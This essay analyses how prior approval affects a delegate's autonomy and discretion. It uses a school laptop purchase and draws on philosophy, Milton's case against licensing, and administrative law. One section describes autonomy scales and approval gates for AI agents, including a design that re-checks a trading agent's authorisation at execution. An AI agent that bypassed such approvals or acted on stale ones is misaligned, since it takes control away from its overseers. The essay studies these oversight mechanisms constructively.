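# Autonomy and prior approval: how much agency a delegate keeps when actions must be authorised in advance

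## What do delegation, discretion and prior approval mean?

In delegation, one party, the principal, gives another, the agent, power to act on its behalf. Companies delegate to employees, clients to solicitors and legislatures to regulators. People now also delegate to AI systems that can search the web, write code and make payments. Principals usually attach conditions to this power. A common one is prior approval, which means the agent must get permission from an approver before an action goes ahead. The approver may be the principal, a third party or a machine. Philosophers, lawyers, economists and computer scientists have written about how this condition affects the agent, but they use "autonomy", "agency" and "discretion" in different senses.

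Suppose a school authority asks a buyer to obtain 200 laptops by 1 September for at most £100,000, or £500 a laptop. The authority is the principal and the buyer is the agent. Someone has to settle the specification, ask suppliers for prices, choose a supplier, place the order, arrange delivery and pay. The buyer's terms determine how much of this he decides.

### One purchase under six arrangements

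When the authority gives an instruction for every step, it makes the decisions. It tells the buyer which suppliers to ring, which model to ask about and, later, which offer to accept. The buyer carries out each instruction and waits for the next one.

Per-action approval moves the initiative to the buyer. He finds a supplier that will sell a suitable model for £480, draws up an order for £96,000 and sends it to the authority's finance officer. The order goes out only if she approves it. If the supplier then offers earlier delivery for another £1,000, he has to ask again.

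A veto that lapses after a fixed time is similar to per-action approval but has a different default, meaning what happens if the approver refuses or never answers. Under this veto, the buyer notifies the finance officer of the same £96,000 order and places it after five working days unless she objects. If she is away for all of August, per-action approval leaves the school without laptops on 1 September, whereas the lapsing veto lets the buyer order them in time.

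With plan approval, the buyer submits a sequence of steps: invite quotes from five suppliers, choose the cheapest that meets the specification, order 200, test ten on arrival, and pay the balance. The officer approves the plan once, and the buyer carries it out without returning to her. Problems arise when events depart from the plan. If the cheapest supplier goes bankrupt, for example, someone must decide whether the approval covers the second cheapest.

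Outcome-level delegation leaves the steps to the buyer. The authority states the number, the date and the ceiling, and may add a limit or two, such as barring suppliers in which the buyer holds shares. Audit afterwards is looser still. The buyer makes the purchase, and in October an auditor goes through the invoices. She can criticise him or recommend a narrower scope (the set of actions he may take without asking again) for next year, but she cannot stop a purchase he has already made. Authorities often add an audit to one of the other arrangements, but in this one it is the only check.

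| Arrangement | What someone judges | When | Who starts the process | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction for every step | Each act | Before the act | The authority | Nothing happens |
| Per-action approval | Each consequential act | Before the act | The buyer | The act does not happen |
| Lapsing veto | Each consequential act | Before the act, within a fixed time | The buyer | The act goes ahead |
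| Plan approval | A sequence of steps | Once, before the first step | The buyer | No step happens |
| Outcome-level delegation | A result and its limits | Once, at the outset | The authority | The buyer carries on |
| Audit afterwards | Completed acts and their result | After the purchase | The auditor | The purchase stands |

Requests for approval also differ in what triggers them. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, a paper on AI systems in regulated settings such as public administration, Safin and Balta (2026) distinguish checkpoints from escalation. A checkpoint is a pause at a fixed step, whatever the quality of the work so far, such as a rule that every order above £10,000 goes to the finance officer. In escalation, the agent decides to stop because the inputs conflict, its confidence is low or the situation lies outside its scope, as when a buyer rings the finance officer because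 a price looks suspiciously low. Escalation takes up less of the approver's time, but it relies on the agent to know when to ask for help, and a buyer who overrates his own judgement will seldom ring.

An approval can also become outdated before it is used. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent whose authorised order is waiting in a queue when new evidence leads the system to cut the agent's trading limit. Software that treats the queued order as already approved will execute it anyway. Shajari's design checks again at the moment of execution and rejects the old authorisation. The school authority could face the same problem if the finance officer approves an order on Monday, the authority freezes spending on Wednesday and the buyer orders on Friday. The risk is greater with plan approval than with per-action approval,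 because weeks may pass between the approval and the last step.

### Two meanings of "authorising an outcome"

Suppose five suppliers each offer three laptop models, with delivery in one batch or two. That makes 30 possible purchases, of which, say, 12 would get the school 200 suitable laptops on time and within budget.

In outcome-level delegation, the authority sets a result for the buyer to pursue and leaves the means open. It thereby approves all 12 options at once. The buyer picks one, and the authority may never learn that the other 11 existed.

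"Authorising outcomes" can also mean that an approver clears every result before it comes about. The buyer would then pick one of the 12 purchases, describe what it will produce (this model, on this date, at this price) and wait for the finance officer's decision. If she refuses, he can propose another, but he can't make any of the 12 purchases until she has approved that particular one. Because he can bring about a result only by acting, clearing results in advance is a way of checking his acts by their expected effects. Taken literally, it may be stricter than per-action approval, because the side effects of an act, such as a delivery lorry blocking the school gate at nine in the morning, are also results that would need clearance.

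The policy "the authority approves outcomes, not steps" could therefore describe a buyer who has 12 open choices or one who has none until someone answers the request for approval.

### Four things called autonomy

Operational autonomy is the extent to which an agent works without another's involvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* similarly describes the technical notion of autonomy as something a system has to some degree with respect to human control. A buyer who works for six weeks without speaking to the authority has a lot of operational autonomy.

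Discretion is room to choose among permitted options by one's own judgement, although the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished several senses of the word. A person can have operational autonomy without discretion, and vice versa. A buyer whose forty-page manual fixes the model, the supplier and the delivery date may work alone all summer without deciding anything. A colleague who has to report to the finance officer every morning may still be free to choose among all 12 purchases.

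Most philosophers use "autonomy" to mean governing oneself as a person. They disagree about what this requires, but *Personal Autonomy* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports wide agreement that brainwashing and addiction threaten it. The entry also argues that anyone who acts must treat her own judgement about what to do as authoritative, even if she judges only that she should obey someone else. By that argument, a buyer who asks permission and accepts a refusal has still decided for himself to comply. A rule about purchase orders is much milder than brainwashing, but years of close checking might conceivably do slower damage, since some accounts in the entry hold that other people can undermine the self-trust a person needs to form her own point of view.

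Whether an AI system could govern itself in this sense is a separate dispute. The encyclopedia's entry on AI ethics ties the stronger notion to responsibility and personhood, but notes that a system can be technically autonomous without raising questions of responsibility. So one can ask how prior approval affects an AI agent's operational autonomy or discretion without first deciding whether the agent is a person.

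The fourth sense is freedom from another's power, which is close to the philosopher Philip Pettit's understanding of political freedom. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies a definition of this type to AI, under which an agent is autonomous only when no principal retains authority over it, regardless of where its goals came from. A self-driving car therefore counts as delegated so long as its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. The definition cannot rank the six arrangements, because the buyer is not autonomous under any of them, including audit, since the authority can always withdraw the task. It does show that abolishing prior approval would not free a delegate from the principal's power, and that a principal who gave up all authority would no longer be delegating.

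### Autonomy scales for AI agents

Engineers have mostly worked with operational autonomy, which they divide into numbered levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlling undersea machines. Several frameworks from 2026 build on a more recent scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which starts by separating agency from autonomy.

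Feng and colleagues use "agency" to mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in practice depends on the agent's tools. Autonomy is the extent to which developers design the agent to operate without its user's involvement. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy, while one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. They argue that even a capable agent therefore has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

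Their five levels take their names from the user's role:

- Operator (level 1): the user plans, and the agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves.
- Collaborator (level 2): both plan and work, and the user can take over at any point.
- Consultant (level 3): the agent does most of the planning and work but asks for the user's expertise and preferences.
- Approver (level 4): the agent involves the user only when it is stuck, needs something such as a password, or is about to do something consequential.
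- Observer (level 5): the user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

Approval appears at both level 1 and level 4 of the five-level scale, so needing approval does not by itself determine how autonomous an agent is. The claim about low autonomy applies to an agent that must consult before every action. A buyer who plans the whole purchase alone and needs one signature on the order would be at level 4, although he cannot buy a single laptop without that signature.

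Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, propose a method for organisations to decide what an AI agent may do, and use that signature to separate two levels on a scale from 0 to 4. At level 2, "Act with Approval", the agent can retrieve information, reason and prepare by itself, but needs explicit human approval for each consequential external action. At level 3, "Bounded Autonomous", it carries out a defined class of consequential actions within an approved mandate and escalates at the boundaries. In their example, a fictional banking assistant reads bills and prepares payments by itself, but needs the client's approval for each payment. The approval covers an exact payee, amount, currency and date, and any change requires a new one. The laptop buyer would be at level 2 under per-action approval and at level 3 under outcome-level delegation. Cuneo and colleagues have not tested the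 method empirically, but the distinction does not depend on such a test.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, draw a similar line but blur it at level A3. At A4, humans set goals, success criteria and limits beforehand and do not approve individual actions. At A3, an action must have human approval, be reversible, or come with some means of limiting the harm. A buyer who could return the laptops within 30 days might therefore order without asking and remain at A3. This is sensible risk management, but it means that two agents at the same level can differ in whether they have to ask.

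These scales leave out much of what restrains a human delegate. Shajari lists professional judgement, separation of duties, supervision and the risk of losing one's job or reputation, and points out that software does not respond to career incentives as people do. A human buyer who can spend up to £100,000 without approval still has reasons to be careful that an AI agent with the same mandate may lack, so prior approval may have to provide more of the restraint on the agent.

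### What prior approval might reduce

Prior approval affects each of the four differently. It reduces operational autonomy almost by definition, since it requires someone else's involvement, and reduces it further the more often the agent has to ask. The agent already lacked freedom from another's power before there was an approval rule, though a rule might make that power more intrusive. The effect on self-government is less clear. The effect on discretion is harder to judge, because the buyer who must ask still chooses what to propose but has lost the final say, the power to make a decision that nobody else can block or reverse.

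The question of how much prior approval narrows a delegate's authority may not have a single answer. Shajari treats one grant of authority as narrower than another only if it is no more permissive in any respect, which leaves some pairs unranked. For example, a buyer with £100,000 and two permitted suppliers can't be ranked against one with £80,000 and a free choice of supplier. Nor can a buyer who may propose any of the 12 purchases but needs approval for each be ranked against one who may choose between only two but can order without asking.

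## What does an agent lose when someone else must say yes first?

People use the word "discretion" to mean both using judgement and having the final say, which makes it hard to state what the laptop buyer loses when the finance officer has to sign each order. In *The Model of Rules*, Dworkin (1967) separated three senses of the word while arguing about whether judges make new law when no existing rule settles a case. He compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, because it exists only as an area left open by surrounding restrictions. A claim that someone has discretion is therefore incomplete until one knows which restrictions the speaker has in mind.

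Dworkin distinguished three senses in which an official can have discretion. In the first, the official must use judgement because nobody could apply his instructions mechanically. A sergeant whose lieutenant orders him to take his five most experienced men on patrol has to work out what counts as experience and who has most of it. In the second, the official's decision is final, as when a head umpire in baseball cannot overrule the second-base umpire's call on whether the runner or the ball arrived first. Dworkin called both of these senses weak. In the third, strong sense, the authority above the official has set no standard for deciding the issue, as when the lieutenant tells the sergeant to pick any five men. The sergeant may still choose stupidly or out of spite, and people may criticise him for it, but he has not disobeyed.

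An agent who needs approval for each action loses the final say but can still exercise judgement. The authority asked for "suitable" laptops, so the buyer has to decide whether a cheap model will survive being carried in a twelve-year-old's school bag and whether a supplier with two bad reviews is reliable. He must make these decisions before he has anything to send to the finance officer.

Whether the buyer keeps strong discretion depends on the finance officer's grounds for refusing an order. Twelve of the possible purchases meet the authority's terms, which don't rank one above another. If she may refuse only an order that breaches the terms, he can pick any of the 12 and she has to sign. If she may also refuse because she prefers another brand, her preferences become a standard he has to meet, perhaps without knowing what it is. Two authorities could both require the finance officer to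 approve every order and still leave their buyers with very different amounts of discretion.

### The parts of a decision

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the economists Fama and Jensen (1983) also divided decisions into parts. They argued that organisations whose decision-makers do not bear the financial risk survive partly because they separate initiating and implementing decisions from ratifying and monitoring them. At the school, the buyer initiates and implements, the finance officer ratifies and an auditor monitors. By this account, the buyer's need for a signature is an ordinary control on someone who spends other people's money.

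Dividing a decision into smaller parts shows more of what passes from the agent to the approver. Someone has to notice a need, frame the options, choose one, decide when to act, have the final say and answer for the result.

| Part of the decision | Per-action approval | Plan approval | Outcome-level delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the need | Buyer | Buyer, mostly before he submits the plan | Buyer |
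| Framing the options | Buyer | Buyer, mostly before he submits the plan | Buyer |
| Choosing | Buyer chooses what to propose | Buyer chooses the plan and then follows it | Buyer |
| Timing | Buyer decides when to ask, but cannot act until the officer answers | Officer controls the start, buyer the rest | Buyer, up to the deadline |
| Final say | Officer, on every order | Officer on the plan, buyer on what it leaves open | Buyer, within the limits |
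| Answering for the result | Buyer and officer | Buyer and officer | Buyer for the purchase, authority for the limits |

The authority noticed the original need for 200 laptops, but smaller needs come up during the work. The buyer may realise that the classrooms have too few sockets to charge 30 machines at once, or that a supplier's delivery dates have begun to slip. Under per-action approval, the officer sees only what the buyer shows her, which gives him some bargaining power. If he never thinks of a good order, her power to reject bad ones does not help.

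Losses from timing are easy to overlook because an approver can cause them without refusing anything, so they don't appear in a count of refused requests. Suppose a supplier offers the laptops at £480 until five o'clock on Tuesday, but the finance officer reads requests on Thursdays. She approves the order after the price has gone back to £500, and the school pays £4,000 more for the same 200 laptops. The buyer noticed, framed and chose as well as he would have under outcome-level delegation.

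Plan approval gives the buyer back most of his control over timing, but it can leave him less room to choose than per-action approval does. If he promises to take the cheapest quote that meets the specification, he settles how to pick a supplier before seeing any offers. The second-cheapest supplier might include a three-year guarantee for £5 more per laptop, or £1,000 in all. He would then have to order the cheapest anyway or go back to the officer, whereas under per-action approval he could have proposed the better offer.

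The last row of the table is the least settled. The buyer and the officer may both have to explain a bad purchase, but this does not determine whether her signature reduces his share of the responsibility.

### Milton's case against licensing

The classic complaint about what it is like to work under such a rule, and what the rule implies about the person under it, comes from publishing. In June 1643 the English Parliament ordered that nobody should print a book, pamphlet or paper until a licenser had approved it. Jebb (1918), in *Milton and Freedom of Speech*, explains that bishops' chaplains had previously examined books. Censorship passed to Parliament in 1641 with the end of the Star Chamber, a royal court, and a board of twenty licensers took over the work. John Milton (1644), in *Areopagitica*, a pamphlet written as a speech to Parliament, asked the members to withdraw the order.

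Milton's first complaint is that licensing insults a competent author. A serious writer who has read, reflected and consulted judicious friends must then submit his work to the hasty glance of a licenser who may be younger, may have worse judgement and may never have written a book. Milton compares the author to a schoolboy under a tutor and to a minor who can appear in public only with his guardian. Parliament had made authors who had done nothing wrong submit all their work to an examiner. Milton says everyone would consider this a disgraceful punishment if a court imposed it on an author convicted of publishing scandalous falsehoods.

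Milton's complaint applies only partly to a delegate. An author writes on his own account, whereas the buyer spends the authority's money and took the job knowing its terms. A rule that covers everyone also need not express a low opinion of anyone. Many organisations require two signatures on a large payment, even from the most senior staff, and few of the signatories feel treated like schoolchildren. But Milton also objects that no number of years, amount of work or proof of ability can free an author from the licenser, and this objection applies well to a delegate. A buyer with twenty years of good purchases might reasonably resent being treated exactly like a new recruit, and an authority could respond by widening his scope as his record grows.

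His second complaint concerns revision. Good writers often think of improvements while the book is at the press, perhaps a dozen times in one book, and the printer dares not depart from the licensed copy. The author must go back to the same licenser, who may be out or busy. Meanwhile, either the press stands idle or the author gives up his best thoughts and publishes a worse book. If each trip takes half a day, a dozen trips take six days, and a sensible author will drop any correction that isn't worth half a day to him. Approval of this kind discourages small improvements most, because asking takes as long for a small change as for a large one. The buyer has the same problem when a supplier offers a slightly better battery after the officer has signed.

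The third complaint is that readers distrust licensed books. Milton imagines one who sees the licence and throws the book away, saying "I hate a pupil teacher". The reader knows nothing about the licenser and cannot tell whether his judgement is good. Milton adds that a licenser's office obliges him to pass only what people commonly accept already, so a licensed book is poor evidence of what its author really thinks. Similarly, a supplier who knows that the buyer cannot make a binding agreement may save his best offer for the finance officer.

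Prior approval can also raise an outsider's opinion of what was approved. Readers of a medical journal trust an article more because referees have examined it, and a supplier may prefer an order with two signatures to an order with one. The effect depends on what the outsider believes about the approver. Milton's reader has no reason to respect the licenser, so the licence lowers his opinion of the book.

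### Harm that punishment cannot repair

Milton wanted the state to watch books closely and to punish bad ones severely after publication. According to Jebb's summary of the end of the pamphlet, Milton approved of an earlier order, from 1642, that required books to carry a registered name, at least the printer's, and let the hangman burn any book that broke the rule.

In the preamble to the 1643 order that provoked *Areopagitica*, Parliament justified licensing by complaining that so many people had set up private presses that no effort could find and punish them all. This is a poor argument for licensing, since a printer who can hide his press from the courts can also hide it from the licenser. Milton noted that the writings Parliament most wanted to suppress were still circulating.

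A better reply is that punishment cannot repair some of the harm authors do. A pamphlet might give the address of a family whom a mob is hunting. Fining the printer a month later does not protect the family, and the threat of a fine deters only printers who expect to pay it. Likewise, if the buyer sends £96,000 to a fraudster who then disappears, the authority can dismiss the buyer but may never recover the money.

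Milton would have agreed that books can do such damage, since he compares them to the dragon's teeth of Greek legend, which could spring up as armed men. But he thought suppression could also do permanent harm, because a truth that a censor rejects may not come back for ages. The risk of irreparable harm therefore doesn't settle whether to require prior approval, since a mistaken refusal may be irreparable too.

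Prior approval makes sense where an action could do quick, permanent harm and a mistaken refusal would do little. A payment to an unfamiliar bank account is a good example, since a day's delay does almost no harm if the account is genuine. The case is weaker for a request for quotes, which the buyer can withdraw by phone. Approval also protects people only if the approver can recognise the danger. A licenser who skims a pamphlet, for example, could miss an address that puts someone at risk.

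### Why plans suffer more than single acts

The author in Milton's *Areopagitica* had a finished text to submit, but many tasks consist of steps that make sense only together. An approver who looks at the steps one at a time can reject a good plan even if she judges each step correctly.

An approver who judges only the first step of a plan may refuse it even when the whole plan is worthwhile. Suppose the buyer wants to pay £1,000 to join a purchasing consortium because members get £2,500 off an order of this size. The plan would save the school £1,500 overall, but membership achieves nothing without the order, so an officer who considers the fee alone sees a £1,000 loss and refuses.

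The buyer can explain the second step when he asks for the first, which helps, but the officer's approval of the first step does not commit her to the second. If he thinks she will approve the second step with probability *p*, the first is worth taking only if 25*p* is greater than 10, or *p* is above 0.4. A buyer who puts the chance at 30% should not join the consortium, even if he and the officer agree that the whole plan is good. Plan approval removes this risk by settling both steps at once.

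An approver who judges each step separately may also approve a bad plan. For example, a supplier might offer a school a free trial of some classroom software. The approver might allow it because it looks harmless, and the teachers might then build their lessons around it. By the time the licence fee comes up for approval, refusing it would mean rewriting a term's work. An approver who had seen both steps at the start might have refused the trial.

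An approver who rarely refuses can still reject at least one step in most long plans. If a plan has 50 steps and each has an independent 97% chance of approval, the chance that all of them are approved is 0.97^50, or about 22%, so nearly four in five such plans would meet at least one refusal.

In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) examined a model of this kind by Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, which made the chance of approval so low that the success of any federal programme looked like a paradox. Alexander concluded that the proof depended on the model's assumptions and computations, that the probability estimates had no empirical basis, and that the model fitted only one special case of how organisations put policies into effect. The 0.97 here is also invented, and real approval rates, including those for AI agents, have to be measured.

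The 22% figure depends most on the assumption that the officer decides each request independently. If her opinion of the whole project determines every answer, she will approve all 50 steps or none, and the chance of getting through is 97%. Even if her decisions are independent, a buyer who can resubmit each refused step once, with the same chance of success, will get each step through with probability 0.9991 and all 50 through about 96% of the time. The plan can also survive a refusal if another step can replace the refused one. The 22% is therefore only the chance of meeting no refusals, and the chance of getting the laptops may be much higher.

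Delay is harder to dismiss. If each of the 50 requests takes one working day to answer and each step must wait for the previous one, the buyer spends ten weeks waiting even if the officer approves everything. With six weeks until term starts, he would do better to look for a plan with fewer steps, even if it is worse in other ways.

### What approval cannot take away

One limit on how much an approver can take over is that she approves an act under a description. The officer signs an order for 200 laptops of a certain model, from a certain supplier, at £480 each, for delivery on 28 August. The buyer still decides the hour of delivery, the wording of the email, whether to telephone the warehouse first and how many boxes to open on arrival. Some of these choices matter. If the lorry blocks the school gate, the officer did not approve the obstruction by approving the delivery.

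The officer could remove some of these choices by writing a longer description. The banking assistant imagined by Cuneo and colleagues, for instance, has much less room to choose than the buyer. But no description covers every feature of an act, and somebody has to apply each new clause. An instruction to open "a representative sample" of the boxes leaves the buyer to decide what is representative. The officer could replace this with "boxes 1, 20, 40 and 60", but the buyer would still have to decide what to do if box 40 arrived wet.

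He usually also keeps the power not to act. Under an ordinary approval rule, the officer's signature permits him to place the order but does not require him to. If he reads on the morning of the order that the supplier is about to go bankrupt, he can wait and tell her.

The other limit comes from a regress, because asking for permission is itself an action. If the buyer needed approval for every action, he would need approval to send a request, and before that, approval to request that approval, and so on, so he could never begin. Any workable approval rule must therefore exempt at least the act of asking.

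An authority can get round this problem in two obvious ways, but each changes the arrangement. The officer could come to the buyer's desk every morning and tell him what to ask for, but then she has taken over the initiative and he is close to working under instruction. Or she could give him standing permission to make requests, which approves a whole class of future actions at once. In practice the problem seldom arises, because most rules cover only consequential actions. The buyer can read catalogues, compare prices and draft orders without asking anyone.

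### Does the remainder deserve the name of agency?

The arguments from description and from regress prove that some choice always remains, but not that it amounts to much. A manager at the same school might tell a clerk which laptop to request and what to write on the form. The clerk submits the form, waits for the signature and places the order. He chose when to press "send", and he needed nobody's approval to submit the request. Someone who follows instructions at every step also has choices this small. If they were enough for agency, all six arrangements would preserve it equally, and the word would be no use for comparing them.

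Feng and colleagues' definition of agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, is more demanding. The buyer forms an intention when he settles on a supplier, but he can carry it out only if the finance officer agrees. It seems too harsh to say he therefore has only half of what agency requires, because people often form intentions that depend on someone else's consent. A man who decides to sell his house needs a purchaser to agree, and nobody doubts that selling it was his own doing. The comparison is imperfect, since the seller can try another purchaser if the first refuses, while the buyer has only one finance officer.

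A more useful test is whether the agent's judgement about the task affects what happens. The clerk fails because, although he could change the order by typing 20 instead of 200, that would be a slip and not a judgement about what the school needs. The buyer passes if he proposed one of the 12 suitable purchases after comparing them all against the school's needs, and if the officer would have signed a different order had the buyer reasoned differently. He can pass even though the officer decides whether the purchase goes ahead, because the buyer's reasons explain why the school has these laptops and not others.

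On this test, the answer depends on the approver as well as the rule. If the officer would sign any of the 12, the buyer has as much choice as he would under outcome-level delegation, but with a delay. If she would sign eight of them, he is in effect choosing among eight. If she has already decided on one and refuses everything else without explanation, he will need between six and seven proposals on average to find it by trial and error. He could choose what to propose each time, but his knowledge of laptops would not affect which ones the school bought.

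## Is an approved act still the agent's own?

When the buyer proposes an order and the finance officer signs it, the buyer's reasons may explain why the school gets those laptops, but both people have brought the purchase about. Whether it is still the buyer's own act depends partly on whether he could intend it while the officer was free to refuse. Philosophers of action have studied a closely related puzzle about people who act together.

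### Can the buyer intend to buy?

Velleman's *How To Share An Intention* (1997) starts from the difference between a goal and an intention. A scholar can apply for a research fellowship and a visiting professorship in the same year, knowing that she can't hold both, and let the institutions decide which she gets. Both are her goals, but she can't rationally plan to take up both, and she probably can't yet intend to take up either, because the awards are not up to her. An intention in this narrow sense settles a question, because it causes the outcome and lets the person who has it treat the question as closed. If the outcome is up to someone else, she can only intend to try for it.

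This makes it hard to see how two people could each intend something they do together. Suppose they decide to lift a heavy sofa. Neither can settle that the sofa will leave the ground while the other still has a say in whether it does. Each can decide whether to lift his own end, and both can have the goal of raising the sofa, but by Velleman's argument neither can individually intend that it rise.

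By this standard, the buyer cannot intend to buy 200 laptops at £480 while the order awaits the officer's signature. He can only intend to send the request and hope she approves it. The officer cannot intend the purchase either, because she can't buy anything he doesn't propose, and he may decide not to place the order after she has signed. Until she signs, nobody at the school intends the purchase in the strict sense, although both of them may want it.

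Michael Bratman, whose account of shared intention Velleman was criticising, replied the same year. He argued that a person can intend something she cannot settle alone if she can reasonably predict that the others will do their part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives the example of someone who intends to work on his tan at the beach this afternoon. He does not control the weather, but he can still intend this as long as he has good reason to expect sunshine.

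In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) held that the people involved must each believe that both intend the joint activity, that each will keep the intention only while knowing that the other has it too, and that they will act if, and only if, both intend to. Each can then regard his own intention as helping to control what they both do, partly because it sustains the other's. *Two (Failed?) Objections to Bratman*, a set of lecture notes, explains that this answers Velleman's argument because intentions that depend on each other settle the matter together, so one person's intention doesn't make the other's redundant. Velleman wrote in a footnote that Bratman had refuted the objection, and that he had let it stand only because Bratman's paper quoted and discussed it.

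Bratman's reply gives the buyer much of what he needs. If the officer has signed 38 of his last 40 orders, he can intend to buy the laptops before she has seen the form, book the storeroom for 28 August and tell the teachers what to expect. But if a new officer has refused half the orders sent to her for no apparent reason, he would be foolish to book anything. Buying the laptops is then only his goal, and he needs another plan in case she refuses.

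A strict officer need not make it harder for an agent to plan. If she refuses every order above £450 a laptop and signs every suitable order below that price, the agent knows in advance which purchases he can intend to make. An unpredictable approver may therefore make planning harder than a strict one does, even if the strict one rules out more options.

Bratman developed his account of shared intention for people who have no authority over each other. He set aside cases such as an orchestra with a conductor and a school trip led by a teacher, and he would presumably set aside an officer who can refuse a buyer's orders. But the buyer needs only to intend his own purchase, not to share an intention with the officer. Like sunshine, her signature can be a condition that he expects to hold when he forms that intention.

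Roth (2014), in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*, objected to relying on predictions about a partner. Suppose Ann and Ben will go for a walk only if both intend to. Before Ann can count on Ben's intention, she must think it is well founded, and it is well founded only if she will intend to walk too. She must therefore predict her own intention in order to form it, and by then she has nothing left to decide. Roth said that this argument defeats a simple version of the predictive reply but not Bratman's subtler one. The argument also doesn't seem to apply to the buyer, because he needs to know only that the officer will sign if he sends the request, which doesn't tell him whether he will send it.

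In another of Roth's examples, which is more troubling for the buyer, someone suggests lunch and a film downtown to a friend, knowing that between the two they will be near a political demonstration and that the friend will join it. The friend does join, but Roth doubs that the two attend the protest together, because one has used the other opportunistically. A buyer might similarly send his orders at five to five on Fridays because he has noticed that the officer signs anything then. He can intend to buy, very confident of approval, but it would be odd for him to claim later that he and the officer had decided together.

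Velleman's own solution was a pair of conditional commitments. One person says "I will if you will", the other replies in kind, and the two statements together amount to "We will". Roth argued that such a pair settles nothing, because if Ann's intention depends on Ben's and Ben's depends on hers, then hers depends on itself. The commitments are then equally consistent with neither of them acting.

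An approval procedure avoids this deadlock because the steps come in order. The buyer sends his request without waiting for anyone, and the officer answers it. Velleman's worry applies only until she signs. After that, placing the order is up to the buyer, so he can intend the purchase even by Velleman's strict standard.

### The bystander who never intervenes

Many philosophers have held that a person is morally responsible for an act only if he could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt (1969) attacked this principle in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* with a thought experiment. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but would rather not intervene unless he has to, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones were going to decide against it, Black would make him decide to do it and do it, perhaps by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain. Jones decides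 to do it for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided the act, but Frankfurt thought him just as responsible as if Black had not been there, since Black played no part in what happened.

The lapsing veto works in a similar way. Suppose the officer would object to any order from a supplier outside the county. The buyer chooses a local supplier because it offers the best guarantee, and the officer reads his notice and lets the five days run out. Her veto ruled out some alternatives, but it does not explain his choice, since he would have placed the same order if she had been on holiday. The purchase is therefore his. If the laptops turn out to be bad, he cannot excuse himself by saying that she would have blocked an order from outside the county. Whether he was free is a separate question, since a power might restrict someone even if it is never used.

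Critics of Frankfurt have asked how Black could know what Jones was about to decide. If an earlier sign guaranteed the decision, something had already determined it, and many defenders of the principle would say Jones was therefore not responsible. If the sign was unreliable, Jones could still have decided otherwise.

The buyer's case does not depend on how this dispute is resolved, because the officer blocks his orders without interfering with his thinking. He can always decide on a distant supplier, even if she then stops the order. An older example from John Locke is closer to his position. A man wakes in a room with someone he longs to talk to and stays willingly, unaware that the door is locked.

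Per-action approval is different, because nothing can happen until the approver acts. Jones would have acted in exactly the same way if Black had died the night before, but if the finance officer had died, the laptop order would have stayed in her tray. Her approval is therefore one of the causes of the purchase.

Needing the officer's approval does not necessarily reduce the buyer's part in the purchase, just as selling a house is still the seller's own act even though someone else must agree to buy it. But a person buying a house decides only for himself, whereas the officer had to consider whether the school should buy the laptops at all, so she shares responsibility for the purchase.

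Jones also knows nothing about Black, whereas the buyer knows he will need the officer's signature and may change his proposal to get it. Suppose he thinks model A is sturdier but has heard that the officer dislikes the brand, so he proposes model B and she signs. The school then has model B because of her, even though she refused nothing.

Frankfurt's paper suggests a way to judge such cases. It proposes replacing the old principle with a narrower one, under which a person is not responsible for an act if he did it only because he could not have done otherwise. A buyer who prefers model B on its merits has no excuse, because he would have ordered it anyway. A buyer who proposed B only because the officer would have refused A has some excuse for choosing B over A. But if he knew B was dangerous, he has no excuse, since he could have proposed nothing and told the authority why.

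### Whose decision was it?

Parliament gives many powers to a particular official and expects that official to use them, so courts sometimes have to decide who really made a decision. In *H Lavender and Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government*, reported in 1970, a company wanted to dig sand and gravel from good farmland in Surrey. The local planning authority refused permission, and the company appealed to the Minister of Housing. He dismissed the appeal, explaining that his policy was to release such land for mineral working only if the Minister of Agriculture did not object, which he did in this case. The court quashed the decision because the policy had in effect let the Minister of Agriculture decide, although Parliament had not given him that power.

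The refusal went out in the Minister of Housing's name, and nobody had forced the policy on him. But once the Minister of Agriculture objected, nothing the company said about the need for gravel could have changed the result.

The Minister of Housing could lawfully have asked his colleague for the agricultural view, given it great weight and followed it in nine appeals out of ten. The decisions would still have been his, provided he considered each objection and was willing to overrule it.

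Two cases from Singapore, whose courts draw heavily on English administrative law, show how judges distinguish following another body's view from surrendering to it. In *Lines International v Singapore Tourist Promotion Board* (1997), a port authority had adopted a condition that committed it to refuse berths to gambling cruises when the police or the tourist board told it to. The judge held the condition invalid because the port had a duty to decide for itself. The invalid condition did not prove that the port had given up its power, however, and after looking at how the port had behaved, she found that it had made its own decision.

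In the other case, *Registrar of Vehicles v Komoco Motors* (2008), a registrar charged a fee on imported cars by applying a fixed percentage to the customs service's valuation, a practice more than 40 years old. The Court of Appeal held that she had not surrendered her power, because the law let her make whatever enquiries she thought fit and she had chosen to rely on customs. After that choice, she only had to calculate the fee. An official can therefore use another body's figures for decades while still exercising her own power to decide.

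The general rule is that an official must not fetter his discretion by binding himself in advance so that he can no longer properly consider the case in front of him. He can do this by taking orders from another body or by applying a policy too rigidly, but having a policy is lawful. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the House of Lords allowed a minister to adopt a rule for deciding grant applications as long as he would listen to "anyone with something new to say".

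An agent who needs someone's approval does not break this rule by asking for it. In *Lavender*, the Minister of Housing was at fault because he added an approver whom Parliament had not mentioned. If Parliament had required the Minister of Agriculture's consent, it would have divided the power between the two ministers, and the Minister of Housing would have done nothing wrong by accepting a refusal.

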